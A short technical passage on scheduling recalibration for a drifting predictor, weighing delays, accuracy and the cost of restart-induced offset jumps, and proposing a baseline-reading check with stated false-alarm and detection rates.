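Without a delay, recalibrating every four weeks is the cheapest schedule that meets the accuracy requirement. With a two-week delay, recalibrating every three weeks costs almost the same as every four, but only the three-week schedule keeps accuracy above 82%. With a five-week delay, accuracy would already be down to 81.2% on a new threshold's first day in service, so no schedule could meet the requirement. The organisation would have to shorten the delay or correct the offset directly with baseline readings.

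Costs change little near the minimum, so a small error in the measured decay isn't expensive, but a restart is. If a restart raises the offset by 1 halfway through a four-week cycle, on top of the steady drift, the predictor makes about 140 additional mistakes a week until the next recalibration. Those mistakes cost around $5,600 in total.

A baseline check after every restart would catch most such jumps. The average of 16 baseline readings has a spread of 0.25. If the operator recalibrates whenever that average is more than 0.58 above its old value, the check will give a false alarm about 1% of the time and detect a rise of 1 about 95% of the time.
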